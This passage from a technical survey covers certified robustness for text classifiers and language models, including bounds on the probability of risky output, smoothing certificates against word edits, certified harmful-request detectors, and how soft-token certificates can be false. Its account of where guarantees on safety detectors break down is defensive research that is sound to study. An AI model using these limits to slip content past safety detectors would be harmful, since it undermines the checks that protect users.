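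| Model | Code: risky | safe | undecided | Toxicity: risky | safe | undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 | 54 | 143 | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 | 59 | 124 | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 | 19 | 161 | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 | 57 | 146 | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 | 25 | 120 | 279 | 1 | 20 |

The baseline samples complete responses and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones, which also gives sound bounds. On toxicity, the tree search proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky with 4.4 times fewer model runs. Sampling is less efficient because it repeatedly draws the likely responses. The tree search took about two minutes per prompt. The models are large by the standards of verification, but the tree search can handle them because it needs only their next-token probabilities and doesn't have to bound any layers.

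The bounds can still be wide. For Qwen2.5-14B on the toxicity task, the average lower bound was 0.004 and the average upper bound was 0.394, so 39% of the probability was unresolved. These bounds were enough to prove most prompts risky but would be useless for proving a prompt safe. Longer responses are harder because the number of fairly probable beginnings grows with length. Because the vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, the method also has to drop unlikely ones, but it adds their probability to the upper bound, so the result remains sound.

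The guarantee applies to one prompt, with sampling at temperature 1. A latent region contains infinitely many vectors, and each gives the tokens different probabilities. Wadhwa and colleagues handle large sets of prompts by drawing 300 at random. In a task about leaking email addresses, they concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial prompts were risky for every model. Sampling latent vectors would similarly estimate how much of a region produces acceptable output, but the sample might miss the worst vector.

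A tree could in principle cover the whole region if bound propagation gave a lower bound on each token's probability over all of Z. The tokens on a path are fixed, so z would be the only uncertain input, and the product of the token bounds would be a lower bound on the path's probability for every z. However, the errors multiply across tokens, so if each token bound is 10% below the true value, the bound for a 20-token response is only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of its true probability.

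### Voting over randomly altered texts

Randomised smoothing, which Wong and Kolter applied to the latent vectors of an image generator, also works on words. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) randomly replaces the words of a text many times, classifies every version and returns the most common label. It then proves that no permitted set of synonym swaps can change that label.

The method uses two lists for each word x. An attacker may replace x with any word on its synonym list. The method draws its random replacements uniformly from another, usually longer list P(x), which contains up to K similar words. A word and its synonyms must have replacement lists of the same length.

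The proof depends on how much these lists overlap. Let q(x) be the smallest share of P(x) that also appears in the replacement list of one of x's synonyms. Suppose an attacker changes x to x′. We can draw the random replacements for x and x′ together so that they are the same word with a probability of at least q(x). If this happens at every changed position, both texts turn into the same random text, which of course gets the same label. The share of votes for any label can therefore change by at most

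Q = 1 − q(x₁) × q(x₂) × … × q(x_R),

where x₁ to x_R are the words that the attacker may change. The winning label may lose this much and the runner-up may gain as much, so the label is safe if the winner's lead is larger than 2Q.

There are too many random versions to classify them all, so Ye and colleagues estimate the lead from 5,000 of them and subtract a margin for sampling error. With two labels, a margin of 0.046 keeps the chance of a wrong certificate to at most 1%.

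Suppose the classifier labels 4,400 of the 5,000 versions of a review positive, a lead of 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76, or 0.714 after subtracting the margin. If two words have synonyms and q is 0.95 for both, then Q = 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. Since 2Q = 0.195 is below 0.714, the method certifies the review. It could still certify the review with eight such words, where 2Q is 0.67, but not with nine, where 2Q is 0.74. A long review has many more words that an attacker can change, so an overlap of 95% is too low to certify one.

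Ye and colleagues therefore build the lists so that many of them overlap completely. They link each word to its synonyms, those words to their own synonyms, and so on. If the group has no more than K members, all of them share the whole group as their replacement list, so q = 1 and swaps within the group don't weaken the guarantee. In larger groups, each word gets its K nearest members. Jia and colleagues had found that merging such chains completely can put "good" and "terrible" together, which is why K can't be too large. With a convolutional network on film reviews, certified accuracy was 65.6% at K = 20, 81.2% at K = 100 and 65.1% at K = 1,000. Accuracy on unaltered reviews also fell from 88.1% at K = 100 to 67.5% at K = 1,000.

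With the same synonym lists, the interval method of Jia and colleagues certified 79.7% of the reviews. The larger advantage of voting is that it uses only the classifier's outputs, so it works with contextual embeddings and subword tokens. Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of the reviews using BERT. Ordinary BERT's accuracy fell from 91% to 20.1% under an attack on the same task.

As with Wong and Kolter's certificates, the guarantee applies only to the vote and has a small chance of being wrong. Each certificate also takes thousands of classifier runs.

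#### Insertions and deletions

Replacement lists, like the regions for word substitution, cannot deal with inserted words. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, delete words at random instead. Each word disappears with probability p, and the classifier votes on what remains. If an attacker makes r edits, each an insertion, deletion or substitution of one word, then with probability at least pʳ the random deletions remove every trace of them and leave the same text as before. By the argument used for synonyms, the vote shares can change by at most 1 − pʳ, and the certified number of edits is

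r = ⌊ log_p (1 − (μ₁ − μ₂)/2) ⌋,

where μ₁ is a lower limit on the winner's share of the vote, μ₂ is an upper limit on the runner-up's, and the brackets mean rounding down. At p = 0.9, vote shares of 0.95 and 0.05 certify five edits. Even a unanimous vote certifies only six. Ten edits would require deleting at least 93.3% of the words, and 50 edits would require 98.6%.

The table compares the median number of edits certified for a RoBERTa classifier with the maximum the formula allows. The certificates have 95% confidence and use 4,000 random versions of each text.

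| Task | Average words | Deleted | Accuracy without deletion | with deletion | Median edits | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 | 3 |
| Film reviews | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 | 6 |
| Spam | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 | 6 |
| Satirical news | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 | 13 |

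Spam and unreliable news reach the maximum because a classifier can often recognise their labels from a tenth of the words. A film review's sentiment may depend on a single "not", so deleting 90% of the words does more damage.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the deletion rate with length, since long texts survive more deletion, and keeps roughly the same number of words from every text. If a text of 231 words loses 90% and keeps about 23, a text of 1,000 words would lose 97.7%. This complicates the proof because an attacker who adds or removes words also changes the deletion rate, so the method checks every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions up to r. The mean certified number of edits rose by more than 50% on average, and the number of texts covered by the median certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. There are also edit-distance certificates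 for convolutional classifiers that limit how much each edit can change the output and need no voting.

#### Certificates around large language models

Voting uses only a classifier's answers, so it works with a large model through its public interface. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* certifies detectors of harmful requests. If random masking hides each token with probability β, a detector whose average score is p_A keeps an average score of at least p_A − (1 − βᵈ) after d substitutions. The paper obtains a bound at least as good by replacing tokens with random ones from the vocabulary, the noise used in some diffusion models. With this noise, a detector built on GPT-4o tolerated an average of 2.02 substitutions anywhere in the request, while one built on Llama-3-8B tolerated an average of 6.41, but only within a block of tokens at the end.

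These numbers cannot be increased using only the detector's average score on random versions of the original request. Some possible detector has that same average score and performs exactly as badly as the bound allows. Increasing the numbers requires different noise, a more stable detector, or knowledge of how the detector works.

*CluCERT* masks some of the words, fills the gaps with synonyms and keeps only the largest cluster of similar results before voting. With ChatGPT-3.5, it reports average radii of 1.58 words for the sentiment of short film-review excerpts, 3.51 for news topics and 1.16 for mathematical word problems. These radii are weaker guarantees than the others because the bound contains a factor for how often the answer changes when an altered word stays visible, and the paper estimates this factor by assuming that two events are independent. The proof also assumes that two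 texts are identical after refilling if they agree on all the unmasked words, which may not hold if the synonyms depend on the masked words.

#### From edits back to paraphrases

An edit limit covers a different set of texts from those a paraphrasing decoder produces. Turning "the acting saved a weak script" into "a weak script, but the actors rescued it" takes eight edits, even without counting the comma, but the median certificate for film reviews covers only two. Inserting "not" takes one edit and can reverse the meaning. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a stand-in for similarity of meaning.

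Wong and Kolter's smoothing over latent vectors would cover a latent ball without soft tokens or logit bounds. But if 99% of the decoded texts get the same label, their formula gives a certified radius of only 2.33σ, while the noise for a 20-token text in Cola DLM is typically 17.9σ long. Certifying a ball therefore requires the decoder to produce texts with the right label from vectors almost eight times as far from the center as the ball's edge.

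## Whether a certificate over soft outputs holds for the emitted tokens

A certificate over soft outputs holds for the text if the certified region also contains the embeddings of the tokens the decoder emits. The softened calculation does not ensure this, and a certificate can be false even when the decoder has only two tokens. Lowering the temperature makes such errors rarer but cannot rule them out.

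### The containment condition

For each z in the latent region Z, let s_t(z) be the soft token at position t and y_t(z) the token that the real decoder emits there under greedy decoding. This gives a set of soft outputs and a set of hard ones:

S = { (s₁(z), …, s_T(z)) : z in Z }
H = { (φ(y₁(z)), …, φ(y_T(z))) : z in Z }

The verifier encloses S in a region R and proves that the classifier gives the same label everywhere in R. If R also contains every member of H, then by the inclusion argument the classifier gives the decoder's text that label too. H has one point for each text, whereas S usually varies continuously with z.

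Containment is sufficient but not necessary. In the earlier example with "good", "fine" and "dull", the decoder always emitted "good", whose embedding lies outside the box around the soft token. The positive label is still correct because "good" scores 1, but we know this only from running the classifier on "good", not from the soft certificate.

### A false certificate from two tokens

Suppose a decoder emits one word, either "fine" with embedding 0 or "dull" with embedding 1. The classifier labels any embedding below 0.7 positive. The logit of "dull" minus the logit of "fine" is z, which ranges over Z = [−0.8, 0.8].

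At temperature 1 the weight of "dull" is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Since the embeddings are 0 and 1, this weight is also the soft token. It ranges from 0.31 to 0.69, which is below 0.7, so the verifier certifies the positive label. But the certificate is false for the half of the region where z is above 0, because there the decoder emits "dull", whose embedding is 1, and the classifier labels it negative.

The soft token averages the bad word with a good one, and the average passes the classifier. A better verifier would not fix this, because the bounds are already exact, and neither would a simpler classifier, because this one only compares a number with a threshold.

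At temperature 0.1, the original region gives soft tokens as high as 0.9997, and certification would correctly fail. But if Z runs only from −0.08 to 0.08, the soft tokens again range from 0.31 to 0.69, and the verifier again issues a false certificate. At every positive temperature τ, some regions extend past the tie at z = 0 by less than τ log(7/3), or about 0.85τ, and this classifier gets a false certificate on each of them.

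The opposite error is failing to certify a region where the decoder emits only positive words. Suppose another classifier computes |x − 0.5| − 0.1 and gives the positive label if the result is above zero. Both words score 0.4, so both are positive. But at z = 0 the soft token is 0.5, which scores −0.1, so the verifier cannot certify the region. This error makes the method incomplete rather than unsound. Running the real decoder at the z that the verifier reports exposes the error.

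### How far a soft token lies from the emitted one

If the top logit is far enough ahead, the soft token is close to the hard one, and a slightly larger region covers both. Suppose token v leads every other token by at least m. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(u_v/τ) gives

p_v = 1 / (1 + Σ_{k≠v} exp(−(u_v − u_k)/τ)) ≥ 1 / (1 + (V − 1) exp(−m/τ)),

where V is the size of the vocabulary. The soft token differs from φ(v) by the sum of p_k(φ(k) − φ(v)) over the other tokens. If D is the largest distance between any two embeddings, then

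‖s − φ(v)‖ ≤ (1 − p_v) D ≤ D [1 − 1 / (1 + (V − 1) exp(−m/τ))].

*Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Rastegar, 2026) gives a slightly looser bound of (V − 1) exp(−m/τ) on the weight outside the top choice. The paper is about networks that use a softmax to choose which of several subnetworks processes an input, but the algebra is the same.

With 50,000 tokens and a lead of 2, the bound is 99.985% of D at temperature 1, which is almost uninformative. At temperature 0.1 it is 0.010% of D. Two measurements of language models suggest which leads are realistic. *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) reports that the top logit's median lead over the second was 3.0 across 30,000 generated positions, but that the lead was 0.023 or less at 1.1% of positions. *Vega-Fafnir* (Khan and R, 2026) reports a lead of 0.375 or less at 10.9% of positions in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model.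 The table gives the bound for these leads as a share of D, again for 50,000 tokens.

| Lead m | Bound at τ = 1 | Bound at τ = 0.1 | Temperature needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 99.96% | below 0.000001% | 0.19 |
| 2 | 99.985% | 0.010% | 0.13 |
| 0.375 | 99.997% | 99.9% | 0.024 |
| 0.023 | 99.998% | 99.997% | 0.0015 |

These figures assume the worst case, where all 49,999 other tokens are exactly m behind. A verifier with a separate limit for each token can tighten the bound by summing the terms exp(−(u_v − u_k)/τ). If one competitor is 2 behind and all the others are at least 15 behind, the bound at temperature 1 falls from 99.985% to 13% of D.

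The temperatures in the last column also widen the logit bounds. At a temperature of 0.024, an uncertainty of ±0.1 in a logit becomes about ±4, and the softmax weights may then take almost any value between 0 and 1.

### Every change of text passes through a tie

The margin bound covers all of Z only if the lead stays above zero throughout, which is impossible when a connected region produces more than one text.

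To see why, let t be the first position at which the token is not the same for all of Z. The tokens before t are the same for every z, so even an autoregressive decoder, which takes those tokens as input, has logits at position t that vary continuously with z. Take two points of Z at which the decoder emits different tokens at t, and let v be the token at the first point. Along a path inside Z from the first point to the second, the logit of v minus the highest other logit changes continuously from at least zero to at most zero, so it equals zero somewhere on the path. At that point v ties with another token for the highest logit, so the lead is zero and the margin bound is D(1 − 1/V), which is nearly all of D.

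A uniform margin bound works only where the decoder emits a single text, and that text can be certified without soft tokens. The bound is useless for a region that contains paraphrases.

Lowering the temperature does not make the soft token converge to a single token's embedding when two logits tie for first place. A lemma in *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (2025) shows that each tied token's weight approaches one half as the temperature falls, so the soft token approaches the midpoint of their embeddings.

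Cooling shrinks the part of the region where soft and hard tokens differ noticeably. Rastegar shows that the average error depends on how much of the input probability lies within order τ of a tie. If the chance of a lead below t is at most proportional to t, the difference between the soft and hard average losses is at most proportional to τ. But a certificate has to cover every point of Z, including those next to a tie.

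#### Which texts a cold soft certificate does cover

The bound is still useful at individual points. With a parallel-output decoder, the soft and real versions compute the same logits. If the verifier has proved the label for every point within a distance ρ of the soft tokens at each position, the proof covers any text that leads by enough at all positions for some z in Z, because the text's embeddings are within ρ of the soft tokens at that z. The proof still covers the text if the decoder also emits it at other latents where its lead is tiny. It can miss only texts that have no z in Z at which they lead by enough at every position.

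The earlier decoder, which emits "was never dull", "was always good" and "was always fine", has such a text in the middle of its region. "Was always good" has its best chance at z = 0.25, where "always" leads "never" by 0.5 and "good" leads both "dull" and "fine" by 0.5. Counting only the listed tokens, the weight of "good" at that point is 0.45 at temperature 1 and 0.99 at temperature 0.1.

Turning this into a guarantee requires proving that no text appears only in thin layers next to ties. With 50,000 tokens at temperature 0.1, the general bound brings the distance below 1% of D only if the lead is at least about 1.5 at every position. A long text will probably fall short somewhere, since Khan and R's figures suggest that roughly one in nine positions may have a lead of 0.375 or less.

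### Gumbel noise and sampling

Because Gumbel noise has no upper limit, a verifier that accounts for it must truncate it. A noise value exceeds b with a probability of about e⁻ᵇ. A text of 20 positions with a vocabulary of 50,000 needs a million noise values, and an interval that contains all of them with 99% probability has to run from about −3.1 to 18.5. Bounds based on this interval could only rule out tokens whose logits are more than 21.6 below the highest logit, and would still not cover 1% of the draws.

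Certifying one fixed draw at a time takes less computation. If 300 independent draws all pass, one can conclude with 95% confidence that at least 99% of draws would. But the soft token of a fixed draw can be far from the hard one. *Training Discrete Deep Generative Models via Gapped Straight-Through Estimator* (2022) derives the expected gap between the two highest noisy logits. When a very likely token wins, the expected gap is roughly its original lead over all the others combined. When an unlikely token wins, the expected gap is about 1, and the actual gap is below 0.1 in about one in ten of these draws. Even at temperature 0.1, the soft token in such a draw gives the winner less than three quarters of the weight.

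Ordinary sampling can produce any sequence of tokens, so a guarantee covering every possible text would hold only if the classifier gave every text the same label. The usual solution is to sample only from the most probable tokens. For example, in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) sampled from at most the 30 most probable tokens, and only from those needed to reach a total probability of 0.95.

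Truncation limits the set of possible texts, but 30 candidates at each of 20 positions still give about 3.5 × 10²⁹ sequences. It also introduces another discontinuous choice. The tokens ranked 30th and 31st may swap places within Z, so the verifier has to include every token that ranks in the top 30 anywhere in Z. The guarantee applies only to a decoder that truncates its output in this way.

### When the decoder feeds its tokens back

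A softened autoregressive decoder can disagree with the real one even at a latent vector where the first token has a clear lead. Suppose the first position chooses between tokens with embeddings 0 and 1, and the logit for the token at 1 is higher by 2.2. At temperature 1, the soft token is 0.9. If the second position produces "good" for a previous embedding above 0.95 and "dull" otherwise, the real decoder receives 1 and emits "good", but the softened decoder receives 0.9 and gives "dull" the highest weight. Large leads in the softened run therefore don't guarantee which tokens the real decoder emits after the first position.

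Rounding errors show how much a single changed token can matter. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) states that the top token changes exactly when a competitor's logit gains more on it than the gap between them. Khan and R ran the same model greedily on the same prompts in several ways that are equivalent in exact arithmetic but round differently. Checking four guessed tokens at a time changed 60% of the 128-token outputs, padding the prompt changed 68%, and processing four prompts together changed 69%. In every case, the first difference came at a position where the top two logits were within 0.375 of each other.

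The effect on the emitted tokens varies. *Text Speeding Itself Up* used a more precise number format, and 94.0% of its outputs were identical to the reference. Of those that diverged, two thirds later shared a run of eight tokens with the reference, and the rest stayed different.

These results also concern the soundness of any certificate that relies on exact logits. Khan and R found that, on their calibration prompts, rounding could raise a competitor relative to the top token by at most 0.375 at 99% of positions, but by 1.375 at the worst one. A verifier could widen its logit bounds to allow for this, which would leave more tokens possible at each position. It could also specify exactly how the decoder must run, since repeating the reference run in the same way changed none of 60 outputs.

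Training can increase the top logit's lead over the second. Nagisettygari (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, penalised small gaps between the two during fine-tuning on grade-school maths problems. This reduced token changes by 35% and the share of diverging outputs from 53.8% to 38.1%, but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. Larger leads mean fewer near-ties and smaller errors in the soft approximation, but a region that contains more than one text will still contain ties.

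### Measured differences between soft and hard tokens

In an early experiment with a communication game, *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (Havrylov and Titov, 2017) trained one network to describe an image in up to 14 tokens and another, the receiver, to pick out that image from among 127 others. When the networks trained with Gumbel-softmax messages and then switched to discrete ones, the success rate fell by up to 20%. Havrylov and Titov explain that the receiver processes a message one token at a time, so discrete tokens can take it through completely different states than softened ones. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a classifier behind a softened decoder, because the receiver is a separate network that labels a message.

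They fixed this by using the straight-through version, which leaves no continuous decoder for a verifier to analyze. Training and testing then used the same kind of message, but the gradient was biased. The bias did little harm there, because after 400 updates the estimated direction broadly agreed with the true gradient more than 99% of the time.

#### Language models that reason in soft tokens

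More recent experiments feed soft tokens back into large language models, which usually write out their reasoning before answering. In *Soft Thinking*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) replaced each reasoning token with a soft token but kept ordinary tokens for the final answer. They reported accuracy gains of up to 2.48 percentage points, but warned that models had not seen soft tokens in training and could collapse into repetition. To limit this, they stopped the reasoning once the model had been confident for several steps in a row.

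Wu, Lu and colleagues did not find the same improvement. The table shows the average score of three 32-billion-parameter models on eight maths, science and programming tests.

| Model | Greedy tokens | Sampled tokens | Soft tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.6 | 78.5 | 72.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.6 | 82.4 | 80.1 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 76.9 | 83.0 | 79.2 |

Soft tokens gave results similar to greedy decoding because the model relied mostly on the top token in each mixture. In almost a million reasoning steps from QwQ-32B, the next prediction after a soft token was nearly always the same as after the top token alone, and often completely different from the prediction after the second token. Even when Wu, Lu and colleagues built mixtures with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the first token came to dominate as the signal passed through the layers. The predictions did differ at some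 steps, however, and the soft reasoning gradually diverged from the greedy text.

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) make the most direct comparison in *The Illusion of Superposition?*. At every fiftieth step of soft reasoning, they replaced the current soft token with its most probable hard token and compared the model's internal vectors. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, was 0.998 for Qwen2-1.5B and 0.996 for QwQ-32B.

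This is good evidence that soft tokens are a close approximation on average, but most of them were barely soft. Their weights had average entropies of 0.10 and 0.18 nats. Two tokens with weights of 0.98 and 0.02 have an entropy of 0.10, whereas an even split has 0.69. The standard deviations were 0.26 and 0.34, larger than the averages, so a minority of the tokens were much more mixed, and a certificate could fail on those. The experiment also changed only one token at a time and left the earlier ones soft, so it did not measure how differences build up through feedback.

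*Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) measured the accumulated effect on final answers by running the same models with hard tokens, soft tokens at temperature 0.5, and nearly hard tokens at temperature 0.0001. The table gives the percentage of problems that two Llama models solved before any further training, with no random noise.

| Model and test | Hard | τ = 0.0001 | τ = 0.5 |
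|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, grade-school maths | 71.4 | 70.5 | 68.4 |
| Llama 3B, competition maths (MATH-500) | 38.0 | 37.8 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3B, olympiad maths | 17.9 | 18.4 | 14.4 |
| Llama 8B, grade-school maths | 82.6 | 82.6 | 81.2 |
| Llama 8B, olympiad maths | 19.6 | 18.7 | 15.7 |

The scores at the lowest temperature are within a percentage point of the hard-token scores, but most differ, so some answers changed even there. Near-ties or rounding may explain this. Equal scores would not prove the outputs were the same, since a model can gain some answers and lose others. Butt and colleagues also trained models on soft tokens, and those models generally did best with hard tokens at test time.

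#### What a mixture leaves out

A classifier's output on a soft token may not summarise its outputs on the tokens in the mixture. Kawamura, Kawaguchi and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models*, tested this in four language models that fill in masked positions in parallel. They measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions, between the prediction from soft tokens and the average of the predictions from all the hard combinations. It ranged from 0.05 to 0.22, and from 0.002 to 0.08 when they averaged log probabilities instead.

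Averaging the logarithms of probabilities suppresses any outcome that is very unlikely under one of the tokens. Suppose a classifier gives the negative label a probability of 0.9 for one token and 0.001 for another. The ordinary average is 0.45. Averaging the logarithms with equal weights and rescaling gives 0.09, so the mixture looks safely positive even though the classifier would label one of the two tokens negative. If text classifiers treat mixtures this way, false certificates could be common near ties. Kawamura and colleagues did not test classifiers, and their soft tokens also mixed in the embedding of the mask. They could check only two to four masked positions, because the number of hard combinations grows exponentially.

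The largest failure was in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), where researchers optimised a sequence of soft embeddings that made a language model answer in German. When they replaced each embedding with the nearest real token, the model gave no German answers. The embeddings could move anywhere, whereas a softened decoder's are averages weighted by its probabilities, so the result probably overstates the problem for softened decoders. But it shows that a network's behaviour at a continuous point may be absent at the nearest token.

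### Settling the question for one decoder

A single latent vector in Z whose decoded text gets another label refutes a certificate. Random sampling is a poor way to find one. If Z in the two-token example ran from −0.8 to 0.0001, the decoder would emit "dull" in only about 0.012% of the region, and 1,000 random latents would miss it about 88% of the time. A better test searches for points where the top two logits are equal, runs the real decoder on both sides of the tie and classifies both texts. This test takes little compute because it needs no bounds, but failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that the certificate holds.

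To show that the soft certificate holds for the emitted tokens, the verifier needs a list, for each position, of every token that the real decoder might emit anywhere in Z. Logit bounds can produce this list for a parallel decoder, and an exact encoding of the token choice can produce it for a small autoregressive one. The certificate holds for the text if the embedding of every listed token lies in the region certified at its position and that region allows all combinations across positions. If an embedding lies outside, the verifier has to enlarge the region and bound the classifier again. But a region built from the listed embeddings alone would be enough for the proof, so once the verifier has the list, it no longer needs the soft tokens.

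## How loose the bounds become when the region covers every token

A region that covers every token the decoder might emit is sound, but it may be too large to certify anything. Interval bounds widen as they pass through a network, and each extra token widens them further. The region may also contain texts that deserve different labels, in which case no proof exists, however tight the bounds are.

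### How a box grows with depth and length

Suppose every layer has 100 neurons, and each neuron multiplies its 100 inputs by weights of +0.1 or −0.1 and adds the results. The rule r′ = |W| r expands a box of radius r to 100 × 0.1 × r = 10r after one layer and 1,000r after three. If the inputs instead vary independently with standard deviation s, each output has variance 100 × 0.01 × s² = s², so the typical change does not grow, because most of the variations cancel.

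A certificate has to cover the worst case, so the typical change is too lenient a standard. For one layer, the factor of 10 is correct, since an attacker can push every input in the direction of its weight's sign. But the worst input for one neuron is rarely the worst for the others, and interval bounds are computed as if all neurons reach their limits together. If we ignore the ReLUs, we can multiply the three weight matrices together before taking absolute values. If the signs are also random, the product's entries average about 0.08 in size, so the true worst case is then about 8r and the interval bound is about 125 times too wide.

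To stop the box from growing, each neuron's absolute weights must add up to at most 1, which here means weights of 0.01. That also limits how strongly the network can respond to a word that should change the label.

Length has a similar effect. A classifier that sums its outputs over 200 positions also sums 200 radii. Averaging the outputs avoids this. An LSTM applies the same layer at every word, so if each word multiplies the radius by 1.05, 200 words multiply it by about 17,000. Training on the bound can prevent this growth, as it did for the LSTM of Jia and colleagues, whose certified accuracy and accuracy under attack differed by only 1.7 percentage points.

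### When any position may change

The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, explain why boxes fail even for a distance of 1. If an attacker may replace any one character with any other, the box has to cover the whole alphabet at every position, so it contains every text of that length. For a text of 100 characters and an alphabet of 60, the attacker has 5,900 possible replacements, but the box contains about 10¹⁷⁸ texts.

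Huang and colleagues avoided this by drawing the box after the layer that pools all positions, which requires running the first layers on every variant. A short film-review excerpt has up to 33,742 variants when any insertion, deletion or replacement is allowed, compared with 206 for typing errors between neighbouring keys. Drawing the box then takes slightly longer than classifying every variant.

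Abad Rocamora and colleagues instead limit how much one edit can change the classifier's score. If y leads another label by a margin g, and one edit can change this margin by at most G, the label is safe from that competitor for ⌊g/G⌋ edits. For a convolutional classifier that adds up its outputs over positions,

G = ‖w_y − w_k‖ × M(K₁) × … × M(K_l) × M(E).

M(E) is the largest change that one edit can make to the embeddings, whether it inserts a character or swaps two distant ones. M(K) is the sum of the sizes of a filter's slices, because each slice is applied to a changed character. The first factor depends on how the final weights of label y differ from those of the competitor k. A margin of 2.5 with G = 1 certifies the prediction against two edits.

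The experiments used character-level networks with a single convolutional layer. The table gives the percentage of texts for one setting per task.

| Task | Unaltered | One edit: exhaustive check | One edit: intervals | One edit: limit G | Two edits: attack | Two edits: limit G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 74.8 | 62.1 | 29.1 | 38.8 | 46.5 | 13.9 |
| Film-review excerpts (SST-2) | 69.7 | 45.2 | 19.0 | 18.7 | 26.1 | 1.8 |
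| Fake news (50 texts) | 98.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 79.3 | 75.3 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 74.6 | 67.4 | 61.5 | 31.4 | 59.8 | 5.9 |

For film reviews, a certificate took about 5 milliseconds, compared with more than two minutes for the exhaustive check. But the method proved only 5.9% of reviews safe from two edits, while 59.8% survived the attack. The same kind of bound was enough for the fake-news classifier because it had a much larger margin.

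These networks had to be trained with each layer's output divided by that layer's limit, which keeps G at 1. On SST-2, ordinarily trained networks were 86% to 89% accurate, but G was between 129 and 2,850 and no text could be certified. With G held at 1, accuracy fell to between 63% and 67%, and 7% to 11% of the texts could be certified. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues instead added a strong penalty on G, one network reached 55.7% certified accuracy and 56.2% accuracy on unaltered texts. A classifier that always gives the same label scores 55.7%, so this network had learned to do little more than give every text the same label.

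### Attention multiplies uncertain quantities

Transformers add a difficulty that convolutional networks do not have, because an attention head multiplies uncertain numbers by other uncertain numbers when the tokens vary. The head computes a query, a key and a value from each token. The dot product of one token's query with another's key gives a score, the softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values.

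Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, presented the first verifier for this architecture. They enclose each product xy, with x between l_x and u_x and y between l_y and u_y, between two linear functions:

l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y ≤ xy ≤ u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y.

The lower limit holds because (x − l_x)(y − l_y) cannot be negative. That expression is also the lower limit's error, so the largest error is the product of the two interval widths. Doubling both widths quadruples it. To compute a score, an attention head in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, adds up 64 such products and divides by 8. If every interval has width 0.2, the error in a score can reach 0.32. At width 1 it can reach 8, enough to change the ratio between two attention weights by a factor of about 3,000.

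Every output of an attention layer also depends on every position, so tracing bounds back to the input takes a lot of computation. Shi and colleagues reduced this computation by a factor proportional to the text's length. Their bounds were significantly tighter than interval bounds, but the regions they certified were balls around the original embeddings, which need not contain the embedding of any other word.

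*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) finds that, for a single attention head, how much of the looseness is unavoidable depends on the shape of the region. If a query and a key both vary within boxes, finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even with two tokens. When the query-key score can vary by about 1 to 2, no efficient algorithm can always estimate the worst case to within 1/200 of the output's range, unless P = NP.

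If each position has a list of permitted words instead of a box, an efficient algorithm can find the exact worst case. With the query fixed, the head's output can reach a value λ only if

Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)(hⱼ − λ) ≥ 0

for some choice of words, where sⱼ is the score of word j and hⱼ is its value in the direction of interest. Each term depends on one word, so the algorithm can pick the best candidate at each position separately. It searches for the largest possible λ and repeats the search for every candidate at the query's position. For 200 words with nine candidates each, it needs about 16,000 scores to cover 10¹⁹¹ texts.

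Drawing a box around the permitted words can therefore turn an easy problem into a hard one. However, a verifier can use the lists of permitted words only at the input. After the first attention layer, each position's vector depends on the whole text, so the verifier has to use continuous regions again.

A better relaxation can still recover some of the loss there. Suppose that moving a key in one direction raises its attention weight but lowers its value. Separate intervals combine the highest weight with the highest value, which no input produces together. Ataei keeps the two connected, and its error shrinks with the square of the region's radius. Across all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the bounds were typically four to twenty times tighter than those of CROWN, a widely used method that propagates linear functions instead of constant limits. These bounds cover one head at a time, under small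 changes to the vectors it receives. The guarantee on their accuracy becomes useless once scores can move by about 1, which a region containing many unrelated tokens would probably allow.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives the tightest bound that score intervals alone allow. For 200 words with fixed values, computing it requires checking 201 combinations of high and low scores instead of 2²⁰⁰. Adding the bound to a CROWN-type verifier significantly raised the share of certified inputs, but the models tested were attention networks for small images.

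Text models such as BERT add further complications because their vocabularies contain pieces of words, so changing one character can regroup its neighbours and change the number of tokens. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cannot extend their limit directly to transformers, both for this reason and because a standard transformer's rate of change is unbounded over all inputs. BERT's vectors also depend on context, so the region has to pass through every attention layer.

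### Learning embeddings that keep synonyms together

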